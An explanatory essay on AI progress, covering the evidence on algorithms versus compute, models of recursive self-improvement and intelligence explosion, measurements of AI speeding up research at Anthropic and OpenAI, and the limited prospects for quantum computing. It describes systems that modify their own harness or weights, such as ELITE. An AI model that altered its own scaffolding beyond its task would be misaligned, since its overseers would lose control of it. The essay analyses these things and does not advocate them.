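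The surveys are weak evidence about what caused AI's progress. Between 59 and 71 people answered each question in 2016, and only 17% of those invited took part in 2022. In 2023, suspiciously many answers were exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests some respondents misunderstood the question. The questions also assume that hardware could have improved more slowly while algorithms improved as before. If Gundlach's team are right, less compute would also have reduced the gains from algorithms.

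In a survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more AI researchers named talent than compute as an important factor in a project's success. This does not necessarily conflict with the low figure for researcher effort, because the survey asked about people's own projects. A single project can fail for lack of one skilled engineer. But several groups often pursue the same idea, so if the field lost half of its researchers, it might lose much less than half of its discoveries.

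## Can AI speed up its own development?

AI systems already do much of the work of building AI systems, including writing code, running experiments, helping design chips and producing training data. In that loose sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) points out that many people use the term only for full automation, where no human needs to intervene. Nobody has achieved that, but partial automation is now routine at the leading companies. It is still unclear how much each improvement adds to the next.

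### Designs, data and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues describe three forms of recursive improvement and compare them to the ways humans became more capable:

- **Better designs.** AI improves the code, architecture or chips of the next system. This resembles genetic evolution, except that AI can edit its "genes" quickly and directly.
- **Better data.** AI produces proofs, software tools and worked solutions that save effort later, because a model can look them up or train on them. This resembles cultural evolution. AlphaZero improved in this way while its design stayed the same.
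- **Better division of labour.** Agents specialise and become more efficient, which frees resources for more agents and further specialisation. Einstein, Genewein and colleagues remark, could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food.

Small versions of the loop already exist. 虎嗅网 describes a system called ELITE that modified its own harness and raised its score on a software-repair test from 60.0% to 85.6%, with no change to the underlying model. In another experiment, a 27-billion-weight model edited its own weights over eight rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems. The same method either had no effect on smaller models or damaged them. Both systems got better at their tasks, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at improving themselves.

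### When does growth become explosive?

Let A stand for the quality of AI and dA/dt for the speed at which it rises. The simplest feedback loop is

dA/dt = kA

where k is a constant. Twice the quality means twice the speed, so A doubles at regular intervals. This is exponential growth. It can produce enormous numbers, but A is finite on every date. A small change to the exponent gives a more general formula:

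dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

If e is above zero, the percentage growth rate rises as A rises. This is hyperbolic growth, and if A starts at 1, it reaches infinity after 1/(e × k) years. If e is below zero, A keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls.

In the table below, A starts at 1 in every case and initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year (k = 0.693).

| Years | e = −0.5 | e = 0 | e = 0.5 |
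|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 56 |
| 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,142 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 32 | Already infinite |

With e at 0.5, the first doubling takes ten months, the second seven and the third five, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 35 months. But after one year the three columns are still close together, so it would be hard to tell an explosion from a slowdown using early data.

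The value of e depends on how much progress extra research buys. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from the economics of innovation, which in simplified form is

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^φ

Here R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers get in each other's way, and φ is below one if ideas get harder to find as the field advances. In the long run, each doubling of effort yields r = λ/(1 − φ) doublings of A.

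Now suppose AI takes over all the research while the number of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives an exponent of λ + φ, so e = (1 − φ)(r − 1). This makes e positive if each doubling of effort yields more than one doubling of quality, and negative if it yields less. The right-hand column of the table fits λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, where each doubling of effort yields two doublings of quality.

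Estimates of r are close to the dividing line of 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which puts r at exactly 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. Nobody has measured either growth rate well enough to determine whether r is above 1.

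AI hasn't taken over all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also worked out a test for partial automation. Raising a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If r is 1, a model that is one point better must make research about 15% more productive for the loop to keep accelerating without extra people or chips.

They compared this with the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9% per point. Passing the test would have required about a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising, which an average over the whole period would not show.

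### AlphaEvolve and faster matrix multiplication

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, provides some of the clearest measurements of AI improving the systems it runs on. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Google reported that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one routine used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%.

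These savings are worth a lot of money to Google, but they are small compared with ordinary progress. On these figures the routine took up about 5% of training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that. If methods improve threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues' estimate implies, matching a single year's progress would take more than a hundred savings of 1%. Chip design may offer larger gains. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI says that AI has improved its chip designs by up to about 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area.

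The routine multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. Such multiplications make up most of the work in training. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations to multiply two grids with n rows and n columns. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and later researchers lowered it to about 2.37. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Andreas Maier explained that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again.

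For n = 8,192, the length of the lists that Chinchilla uses for each token, n³ is 861 times n^2.25, so the gain is large on paper. But the exponent leaves out a constant that multiplies the number of operations. If the new method took a million times n^2.25 operations, it would need fewer than the schoolbook method only when n exceeded 100 million. A grid with 100 million rows and columns has about 140,000 times as many entries as Chinchilla has weights.

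The methods with exponents near 2.37 have such large constants that nobody uses them. Even Strassen's method, which saves operations on grids of ordinary size, is rare in AI because it needs extra memory and loses some accuracy, and because AI chips have circuits built for the ordinary method. So the 2026 result will probably not change how companies train models unless someone finds a version with a small constant. AlphaEvolve's 23% came from a simpler improvement, a better way of dividing a large multiplication into pieces that suit the chip. The proof matters more as evidence that AI can do original research on algorithms, in an area where specialists had worked for more than fifty years.

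### How much faster is AI research now?

AI writes most of the code at some leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, according to 虎嗅网, but only 11.9% of proposed changes needed little human involvement.

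Lines of code are a poor measure of research. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and its engineers now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it. Epoch AI instead used language models to estimate how long each change to OpenAI's Codex software would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have chosen to build less.

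Researchers' use of agents has risen even faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Epoch AI found in October that this spending had recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, since another year of it would bring the median to about $2.5 million per researcher per day.

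High spending means researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. OpenAI's agents did very little high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once.

Controlled measurements are scarce. In the best-known one, in 2025, the research organisation METR randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The 16 experienced programmers who took part were 19% slower with AI, as the programmer Simon Willison reported. The tools were from early 2025 and are now far out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The people who gained most from AI were probably the least willing to give it up, so the larger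 trial probably understates the benefit.

METR then studied Anthropic from the inside and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI's own contribution probably explains most of the change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", although the company had said only that it might soon do so.

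Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that research work must have become much more than twice as fast, because AI assistance doesn't directly supply chips or data. This is reasonable if those inputs grew no faster than before. But the METR study had no control group, and Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the acceleration came from AI.

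A twofold speed-up is also compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. A tool can double the speed of research once and then add no further speed-up. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the next model adds a further speed-up even when the company hires nobody and buys no chips. Cotra writes on the title page that a "naive extrapolation" of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, but this assumes that the acceleration will compound, which is disputed.

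Tests of the models give mixed results. Anthropic regularly asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small model. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Inventing a new method is much harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to match the gain from a recent training technique that the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, so the exact percentage means little.

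*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested 13 models on 45 tasks from across AI research. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. A perfect score can mean zero loss, which no language model can reach, so these percentages understate how well the models did. Even so, AI did far better on Anthropic's speed test. AI is now excellent at improving a metric that someone else has chosen, but much weaker at finding new ways to train a model.

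This weakness matters less if progress comes mostly from small gains, many of which AI can already find, than if it depends on rare inventions like the transformer.

### Do experiments limit the speed-up?

The main objection to a rapid intelligence explosion is that research requires experiments as well as thinking. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 for writing code and studying results and 60 for waiting while experiments run. If AI does the 40 days of work ten times faster, the project still takes 64 days, and even if AI does it instantly, the project takes 60. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. To finish in under 60 days, the project would need fewer or shorter experiments, or more computers to run them on.

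Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well thinking can replace experiments. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily swap one for the other should respond to such a change by using much more compute per researcher. At these companies, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per researcher, so compute and researchers look like good substitutes.

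But the companies were also building larger models, and a test on a larger model takes more compute. When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, the estimate fell to −0.1, which is not statistically different from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments. Adding many AI researchers would then cause an intelligence explosion only if φ were above 1, and in that case human researchers could have caused one without AI.

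The data are too limited to show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research always used a third as much compute as final training runs, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate, for the same company and year, that experiments used nine times as much. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

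AI that is better at research could speed up its own development without more chips, by choosing more promising experiments and learning more from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. But small tests can miss inventions like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Even if AI discovered something similar, it might be of little use until somebody built large enough computers.

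METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic so far that would stop research from speeding up further. In August 2026, OpenAI was running a record number of experiments per researcher. But both companies were adding compute quickly at the time, so we can't tell from either case what would happen if the number of chips stopped growing.

Computing power may keep growing, because AI can help produce more chips and pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several feedback loops together, in which progress in one research field helps others and higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined loops outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and just 5% automation in other sectors led to a mathematical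 singularity within six years.

Forethought makes a similar argument with rough odds, which are the judgement of a few researchers. It gives better software alone about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration, better chip technology about 65%, and the production of more chips about 80%. The odds are higher for the two chip loops because they directly ease the shortage of compute. They are also slower, since factories and power plants take years to build, so producing more chips is the most likely to sustain an acceleration but the least likely to cause a sudden jump.

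*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) questions the assumption behind most such models that enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because each round of changes has to wait for the results of the one before. AI research has the same problem, since the steps of a training run must happen in order. Trammell still expects automation to speed up innovation greatly, but if the tools for dividing up research improve too slowly, the result could be faster exponential growth instead of an explosion.

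### Could a large team of agents be superintelligent?

Genewein and colleagues suggest that many human-level agents could together form a superintelligence, much as a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Unlike people, agents can share everything they know almost instantly. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so a company of agents would need fewer layers of management.

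An institute also benefits from employing people who think differently, while copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a thousand agents each estimate some quantity and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of their answers is only about as accurate as the average of ten independent estimates. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may be able to train more varied agents in future.

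The most impressive result so far from a team of AI agents comes from Anthropic, where a group of Claude agents worked in April 2026 on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed and tested their own ideas and shared what they found. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using around $18,000 of compute, but they worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people. Their solution didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

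Teams of AI agents do worse when a task is hard to divide. Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). A team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Newer models may coordinate better, but adding agents doesn't reduce the number of steps that must be done in order.

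Genewein and colleagues accept that today's teams of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial, for example when copies of the same model get different instructions. They leave open whether such copies can become more intelligent as a group. Trammell proposes a direct test in which increasingly large groups of agents work on the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

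## Would quantum computers make AI more capable?

A quantum computer stores and processes information in physical systems that follow the rules of quantum mechanics, such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits. For a few kinds of problems, it needs far fewer steps than an ordinary, or "classical", computer. Nobody has shown that training a large neural network is one of these problems.

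### Qubits, superposition and interference

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum version, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Physicists call this combination of 0 and 1 a superposition. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, and the chance of each result is the square of its amplitude. For example, a qubit with amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 has a 36% chance of giving 0 and a 64% chance of giving 1. Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each further qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so 50 qubits have about 10^15.

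A quantum computer can apply one operation to all the amplitudes in a superposition at once, but a measurement returns a single answer and destroys the superposition. The computer therefore can't simply try every answer at once and pick the right one, as people often conclude. If it put a million candidate answers into an equal superposition and then measured them, it would return one at random, which is no better than guessing.

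Quantum algorithms get their power from interference. Amplitudes can be negative, so a good algorithm can make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel while those of right answers add up. Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm is a simple example. Suppose one of four boxes contains a prize.

1. The computer gives each box an amplitude of 1/2, so each has a 25% chance of being the result.
2. It checks the boxes once, in superposition. The check changes the prize box's amplitude to −1/2 and leaves the others alone.
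3. The average amplitude is now 1/4. The computer reflects every amplitude around this average, which means replacing each amplitude a with 1/2 − a. The empty boxes go to 0 and the prize box goes to 1.

A measurement now finds the prize with certainty after one check, while a person might need three. With more boxes, each round moves only a little amplitude to the right one. Searching a million boxes takes about 785 rounds, while an ordinary search takes 500,000 checks on average. This is called a quadratic speed-up, because the number of steps grows with the square root of the number of boxes. Researchers have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better at a search without clues.

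### Faster, but not able to compute anything new

Some people expect quantum computing to produce a leap in machine intelligence. *Quantum computing + AI + agents = AGI?* (Koetsier, 2026) asks whether combining today's best AI with quantum computers might produce "some form of AGI". *Quote of the day by IBM's Darío Gil* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats Gil's remark that even a billion connected supercomputers couldn't do the calculations of future quantum machines. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), by researchers at Google, suggests that AI and quantum computing could eventually unite "into a single quantum intelligence".

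The usual argument that quantum computers would improve AI works only if they are faster at the calculations AI uses. The argument is that AI has improved with more computing power, so vastly faster computers should produce vastly better AI.

Quantum computers can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't also compute with enough time and memory. The state of a quantum computer is a list of amplitudes, and each operation changes the list by multiplication and addition, which any computer can do. But the list can be very long. At 16 bytes per amplitude, the list for 50 qubits takes up 18 million gigabytes, and the list for 300 qubits has more amplitudes than the observable universe has atoms. Gil may therefore be right about some calculations, but the difference is in speed and memory.

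The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human thought depends on physical processes that no computer can reproduce. If he is right, quantum computers couldn't reproduce them either, because ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers. A quantum computer's value for AI would depend, like any other chip's, on how much work it did per dollar.

### Getting data in and answers out

*Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) surveys quantum algorithms that might speed up deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. It finds a serious obstacle in every area it examines.

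Loading the data is often the first problem. The number of steps in the best-known quantum algorithm for linear equations grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns. For a billion unknowns, the base-2 logarithm is about 30. But reading in a billion ordinary numbers takes a billion steps, which eliminates the speedup.

Many proposals therefore assume a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which could deliver many stored numbers in superposition. Gundlach and colleagues warn that building a reliable one may be as hard as building the quantum computer, or impossible. A QRAM would also need many ordinary processors to keep it working, and those processors could often solve the original problem on their own.

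Reading the result out is just as difficult. In principle, the amplitudes of 37 qubits could represent all 70 billion of Chinchilla's weights. But measuring 37 qubits gives only 37 bits. At 16 bits per weight, recovering all the weights would take at least 30 billion runs. Quantum algorithms do better when the user wants a short answer, such as a single average. In one proposal for training neural networks, the quantum computer would output the answers a trained network would give, but not its weights, so a company couldn't copy the network onto ordinary chips.

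Slow hardware is another obstacle, even for matrix multiplication. A quantum computer can multiply two grids of n rows and n columns in about n² steps (more if the result must be precise), about n times fewer than the schoolbook method. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that GPUs do about 10^13 times as many operations as a quantum computer of the same cost:

- Quantum operations are about 1,000 times slower.
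- Error correction slows them by another factor of 100.
- A dollar buys about 10^8 times as much parallel processing on GPUs.

The quantum method would therefore pay off only for grids with more than 10^13 rows. Chinchilla represents each token with 8,192 numbers.

### Training a quantum neural network

Researchers can build a neural network out of quantum operations instead of using a quantum computer to speed up an ordinary network. Its adjustable settings serve as its weights. An ordinary computer chooses the settings, the quantum computer runs the circuit, and the measurements show how to improve the settings. Each input can be small, so the whole dataset doesn't have to be loaded at once.

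These circuits are hard to train because their gradients tend to vanish. In a large circuit with random starting settings, changing one setting usually has almost no effect on the result. If the typical squared gradient halves with every added qubit, it would be about 10^-15 at 50 qubits, and the computer would need roughly 10^15 runs to determine which way to move a single setting. At a million runs a second, that would take about 36 years.

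Even without this problem, the standard method of computing gradients runs at least two versions of the circuit for each setting. A quantum network with 70 billion settings, as many as Chinchilla has weights, would need at least 140 billion circuit evaluations for every training step. Ordinary training computes all the gradients together, which takes only about twice as much computation as making the prediction.

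Circuits with a simpler structure can avoid vanishing gradients, but that structure often lets an ordinary computer simulate them. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Deep Learning*, call the balance between what a circuit can represent, how easily it trains and how hard it is to simulate a central unresolved problem. Quantum convolutional networks, for example, did well in experiments, but researchers then showed that ordinary computers could simulate them and that the test data had been easy. According to Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions*, such results have left "few claims of quantum advantage unchallenged".

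*Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (Kerenidis, 2026) proposes a circuit that might escape the trade-off. It has an adjustable number of particles, k, spread over n qubits. The best known simulation methods take time that grows exponentially with k, while the typical squared gradient shrinks only in proportion to k³/n⁵. With 100 particles and 250 qubits, the squared gradient is about one in a million, which is large enough to measure. At 120 particles, a supercomputer doing 10^18 operations a second couldn't simulate even one answer per second.

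This is an advance if the design works on actual hardware. But a function can be hard to simulate without being useful, and Kerenidis accepts that only tests on real tasks can show whether these circuits learn anything valuable.

### Ordinary algorithms that caught up

Kerenidis also co-invented a quantum algorithm for recommending products, such as films, to customers. It seemed exponentially faster than any method for ordinary computers until 2018, when Ewin Tang found an algorithm for ordinary computers that closed most of the gap.

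Tang noticed that the quantum algorithm relied on a special way of storing customers' ratings. The same storage method would let an ordinary computer pick ratings at random, with larger ones more likely to come up, much as a quantum measurement does. A small sample chosen this way is enough for a good recommendation. Tang and others later extended the idea to a broad class of linear algebra problems, some of them common in machine learning.

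These results reduced the quantum advantage but didn't always remove it. As Kerenidis points out, an exponential speed-up became a polynomial one, meaning the number of steps the ordinary algorithm takes is at most some fixed power of the number the quantum algorithm takes, though that power can be large. Tang's algorithms also seem slower in practice than the ordinary methods companies already use. They mainly showed that many impressive comparisons had depended on giving the quantum computer better access to the data.

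### When does a quadratic speed-up pay off?

Grover's algorithm applies to a wide range of problems, including the search for good training settings. Whether it saves any time depends on how long each quantum step takes.

Even a good qubit makes an error about once in a thousand operations, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit and keep checking them for errors. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimated that one basic logical operation would take about 170 microseconds on a superconducting machine. An ordinary processor can do an equivalent operation in a third of a nanosecond.

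Suppose that checking one candidate takes 100 such operations. The quantum computer needs 17 milliseconds per check, and one ordinary processor core needs 33 nanoseconds. With a quadratic speed-up, M quantum checks do the work of M² ordinary ones. The two computers take the same time when

M × 17 milliseconds = M² × 33 nanoseconds

This gives M ≈ 515,000, which takes 2.4 hours. On any shorter problem, the ordinary computer wins.

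Comparing a quantum computer with a single processor core understates what ordinary computers can do, because an ordinary search divides easily among many processors. With 3,000 processors, the break-even point rises from 2.4 hours to 7,200 hours, or about ten months. Quantum computers gain less from working in parallel. If 3,000 of them split the candidates evenly, they would finish only about 55 times faster than one, because a quantum computer's search time is proportional to the square root of the number of candidates it searches.

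The table applies the same assumptions to larger speed-ups.

| Speed-up | Break-even time against one core | Against 3,000 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (M² ordinary checks) | 2.4 hours | 10 months |
| Cubic (M³) | 12 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Quartic (M⁴) | 1.4 seconds | 20 seconds |

These figures make the quantum computer look better than it would in practice, because a useful check usually takes many more than 100 operations. For a more realistic optimisation method, Babbush and colleagues calculated a break-even time of 320 days against a single classical processor core.

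The estimates of error-correction overhead are several years old, and improvements could greatly shorten the break-even time. With a quadratic speed-up, making each quantum step ten times faster cuts it a hundredfold. But *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026), which reviews later studies, still concludes that "quadratic advantages rarely survive error-correction overhead". Larger speed-ups are more promising. For a family of algorithms called quantum walks, *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) estimates that the best earlier method would take about 1,000 years to break even and a new one under a day, under the same optimistic assumptions about hardware.

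Searches in AI are far too small for Grover's algorithm to help. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that using it to tune a network's training settings would be worthwhile only for a search of at least about 10^24 experiments. The largest such search they knew of had several hundred.

The results of these experiments also vary by chance, and earlier proofs suggested that noisy checks destroy Grover's advantage. *Oracle Distillation* (2026) shows that the advantage can survive some kinds of noise if the errors affect qubits locally and are rare enough. This removes one objection, but the slow steps are still an obstacle.

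### Why large speed-ups need structure

Much larger speed-ups are possible when a problem has the right hidden pattern. Shor's algorithm, which could break widely used encryption, factors large numbers by finding how often a sequence repeats. The amplitudes for wrong repeat lengths cancel only because the sequence repeats exactly.

Researchers have long suspected that exponential speed-ups always depend on such structure. To make this precise, they count queries, the number of times an algorithm reads from its input. They conjecture that if a quantum algorithm answers yes or no after T queries, an ordinary algorithm can estimate the chance of a "yes" on almost every possible input using at most some fixed power of T queries. If they are right, an exponential speed-up could occur only on a tiny fraction of inputs, such as those that repeat exactly.

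Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis reduced this to a question about polynomials, which are sums of products of variables:

1. The chance of a "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, and no term multiplies more than 2T of them.
2. If the chance varies much between inputs, Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured, then at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it.
3. An ordinary algorithm can look at that bit, work out which remaining bit now matters most, and repeat until the rest hardly matter.

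Earlier proofs guaranteed only an influence that shrank exponentially with T, and a proof announced in 2019 had to be withdrawn. *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, August 2026) settled the question for algorithms that make their queries in a few parallel rounds. It showed that an exponential speed-up without structure would need many successive rounds. This was notable because several famous quantum algorithms make all their queries in a single round.

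The full proof came in November, when Turturean (2026) showed in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* that some bit always has an influence of at least (v/d)^7, where v is the variance of the polynomial and d is its degree. Copies of an unreleased Anthropic model found the proof while working inside a system that Turturean built at the company Physical Superintelligence, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives a shorter argument. Genewein and colleagues list Turturean's result, a limit on quantum computers, among the achievements of current AI.

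Still, the theorem doesn't rule out a quartic speed-up, which could be very valuable. It guarantees an ordinary algorithm that makes at most (4T)^8/(e^14 × f^8) queries, where e is the allowed error and f is the fraction of inputs on which it may fail. If T is 10 and both e and f are 0.1, the limit is about 7 × 10^34 queries. Doubling T multiplies the limit by only 256, so it doesn't grow exponentially with T.

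It also covers only yes-or-no questions. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, point to a search problem whose solution is a long string. A quantum computer can solve it on random input with exponentially fewer queries than a classical computer.

The theorem leaves open whether quantum computers could speed up AI training, because language has plenty of structure. But the known exponential speed-ups rely on exact mathematical patterns, and nobody has found one in next-token prediction that a quantum computer could exploit. Tomašev and colleagues remark that many real problems do not seem "sufficiently quantum shaped".

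### The best evidence for an advantage on ordinary data

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for quantum machine learning. It proves that a small quantum computer can do some tasks for which an ordinary computer would need exponentially more memory. Two of these tasks are sorting examples into two classes and compressing each example into a single informative number.

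In this setting, examples arrive one at a time, and the computer discards each one after using it. If each example has D features, such as the words in a review, the number of logical qubits needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of D. With a similar number of examples, an ordinary computer that can store only D^0.99 numbers will fail. The proof doesn't assume that quantum computers are faster.

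The method, called quantum oracle sketching, replaces QRAM:

1. Each example causes a small change to the amplitudes that correspond to it.
2. Over many examples, these changes add up to the operation that a QRAM would have provided.
3. The quantum computer uses this operation to solve the problem.
4. Repeated measurements produce a compact model that an ordinary computer can use on new examples.

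To use the operation Q times on a dataset of N items with a total error of e, the computer needs roughly N × Q²/e examples. With a million items, ten uses and an error of 0.1, it needs a billion examples. The method saves memory but still has to read all the data.

The proof also assumes that most features of each example are zero, that small errors in the data don't greatly change the solution, and that a new example lies clearly on one side of the boundary between the classes. For compression, it assumes that the main pattern stands out from the others and that the algorithm starts with a rough guess at it. Zhao and colleagues used specially constructed hard cases to prove the limit on ordinary computers, so ordinary methods may need less memory on typical data.

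They tested the idea on film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and on measurements of gene activity in blood cells. With fewer than 60 logical qubits, their method matched ordinary methods that used 10,000 to a million times as much memory. The team calculated these results on ordinary computers, without using a quantum computer, and relied on the method's mathematical guarantees to predict its accuracy instead of simulating the full circuits.

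These results have little bearing on large language models. The classifier draws a single flat boundary between two classes, which is far simpler than predicting the next token. AI developers can also store their data, since sixty trillion tokens at four bytes each would fit on about ten large hard drives. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory may well be faster.

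The memory saving would matter only for enormous problems. With a million features, D^0.99 is about 870,000 numbers, which any phone can hold. The largest supercomputers can hold around 10^15 numbers in memory. If a dataset had that many examples and a quantum computer took a microsecond to process each one, processing them all once would take more than 30 years. The method looks more useful for particle colliders and sky surveys, which can produce data faster than scientists can store it.

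### Hardware in 2026 and the indirect route through chemistry

Engineers have shown that error correction works on a small scale. Ji and colleagues describe experiments with logical qubits made from superconducting circuits, trapped ions and neutral atoms. On Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, about a hundred physical qubits formed one logical qubit, and the error rate roughly halved with each move to the next larger code.

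Useful machines will have to be much larger. The design that Babbush and colleagues assumed in 2020 uses around 1,800 physical qubits per logical qubit, so even Zhao's 60 logical qubits would require more than 100,000 physical ones. Newer designs may need far fewer.

*The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (Babbush, King and colleagues, 2025) reports that experimentalists expect today's technology to reach at least hundreds of logical qubits. But it also says that no quantum computer had shown a conclusive advantage on a problem of practical importance by the end of 2025, and that any practical advantage in the next two decades will probably need a speed-up larger than quadratic. Babbush, King and their colleagues all work at Google Quantum AI, so they have little reason to understate the technology's prospects. In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues still described quantum technology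 as in some respects "in its infancy".

Quantum computers could also help AI indirectly, by simulating chemistry and materials. Electrons in a molecule follow quantum rules, and describing them exactly can take exponentially many numbers. Ordinary computers have to approximate, while qubits can follow the same rules directly. Google's team has studied possible uses in battery design, fusion energy and drug discovery. Better materials or cheaper electricity might eventually allow more AI computing, but engineers would still have to make, test and mass-produce any designs that came out of the simulations.

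Simulations could also supply training data. A quantum computer might calculate the properties of thousands of molecules, and a neural network could learn from the results to predict the properties of other molecules. This would make AI better at chemistry but wouldn't obviously improve its general reasoning. If the network learned well enough from a few examples, chemists would no longer need the quantum computer for that problem.

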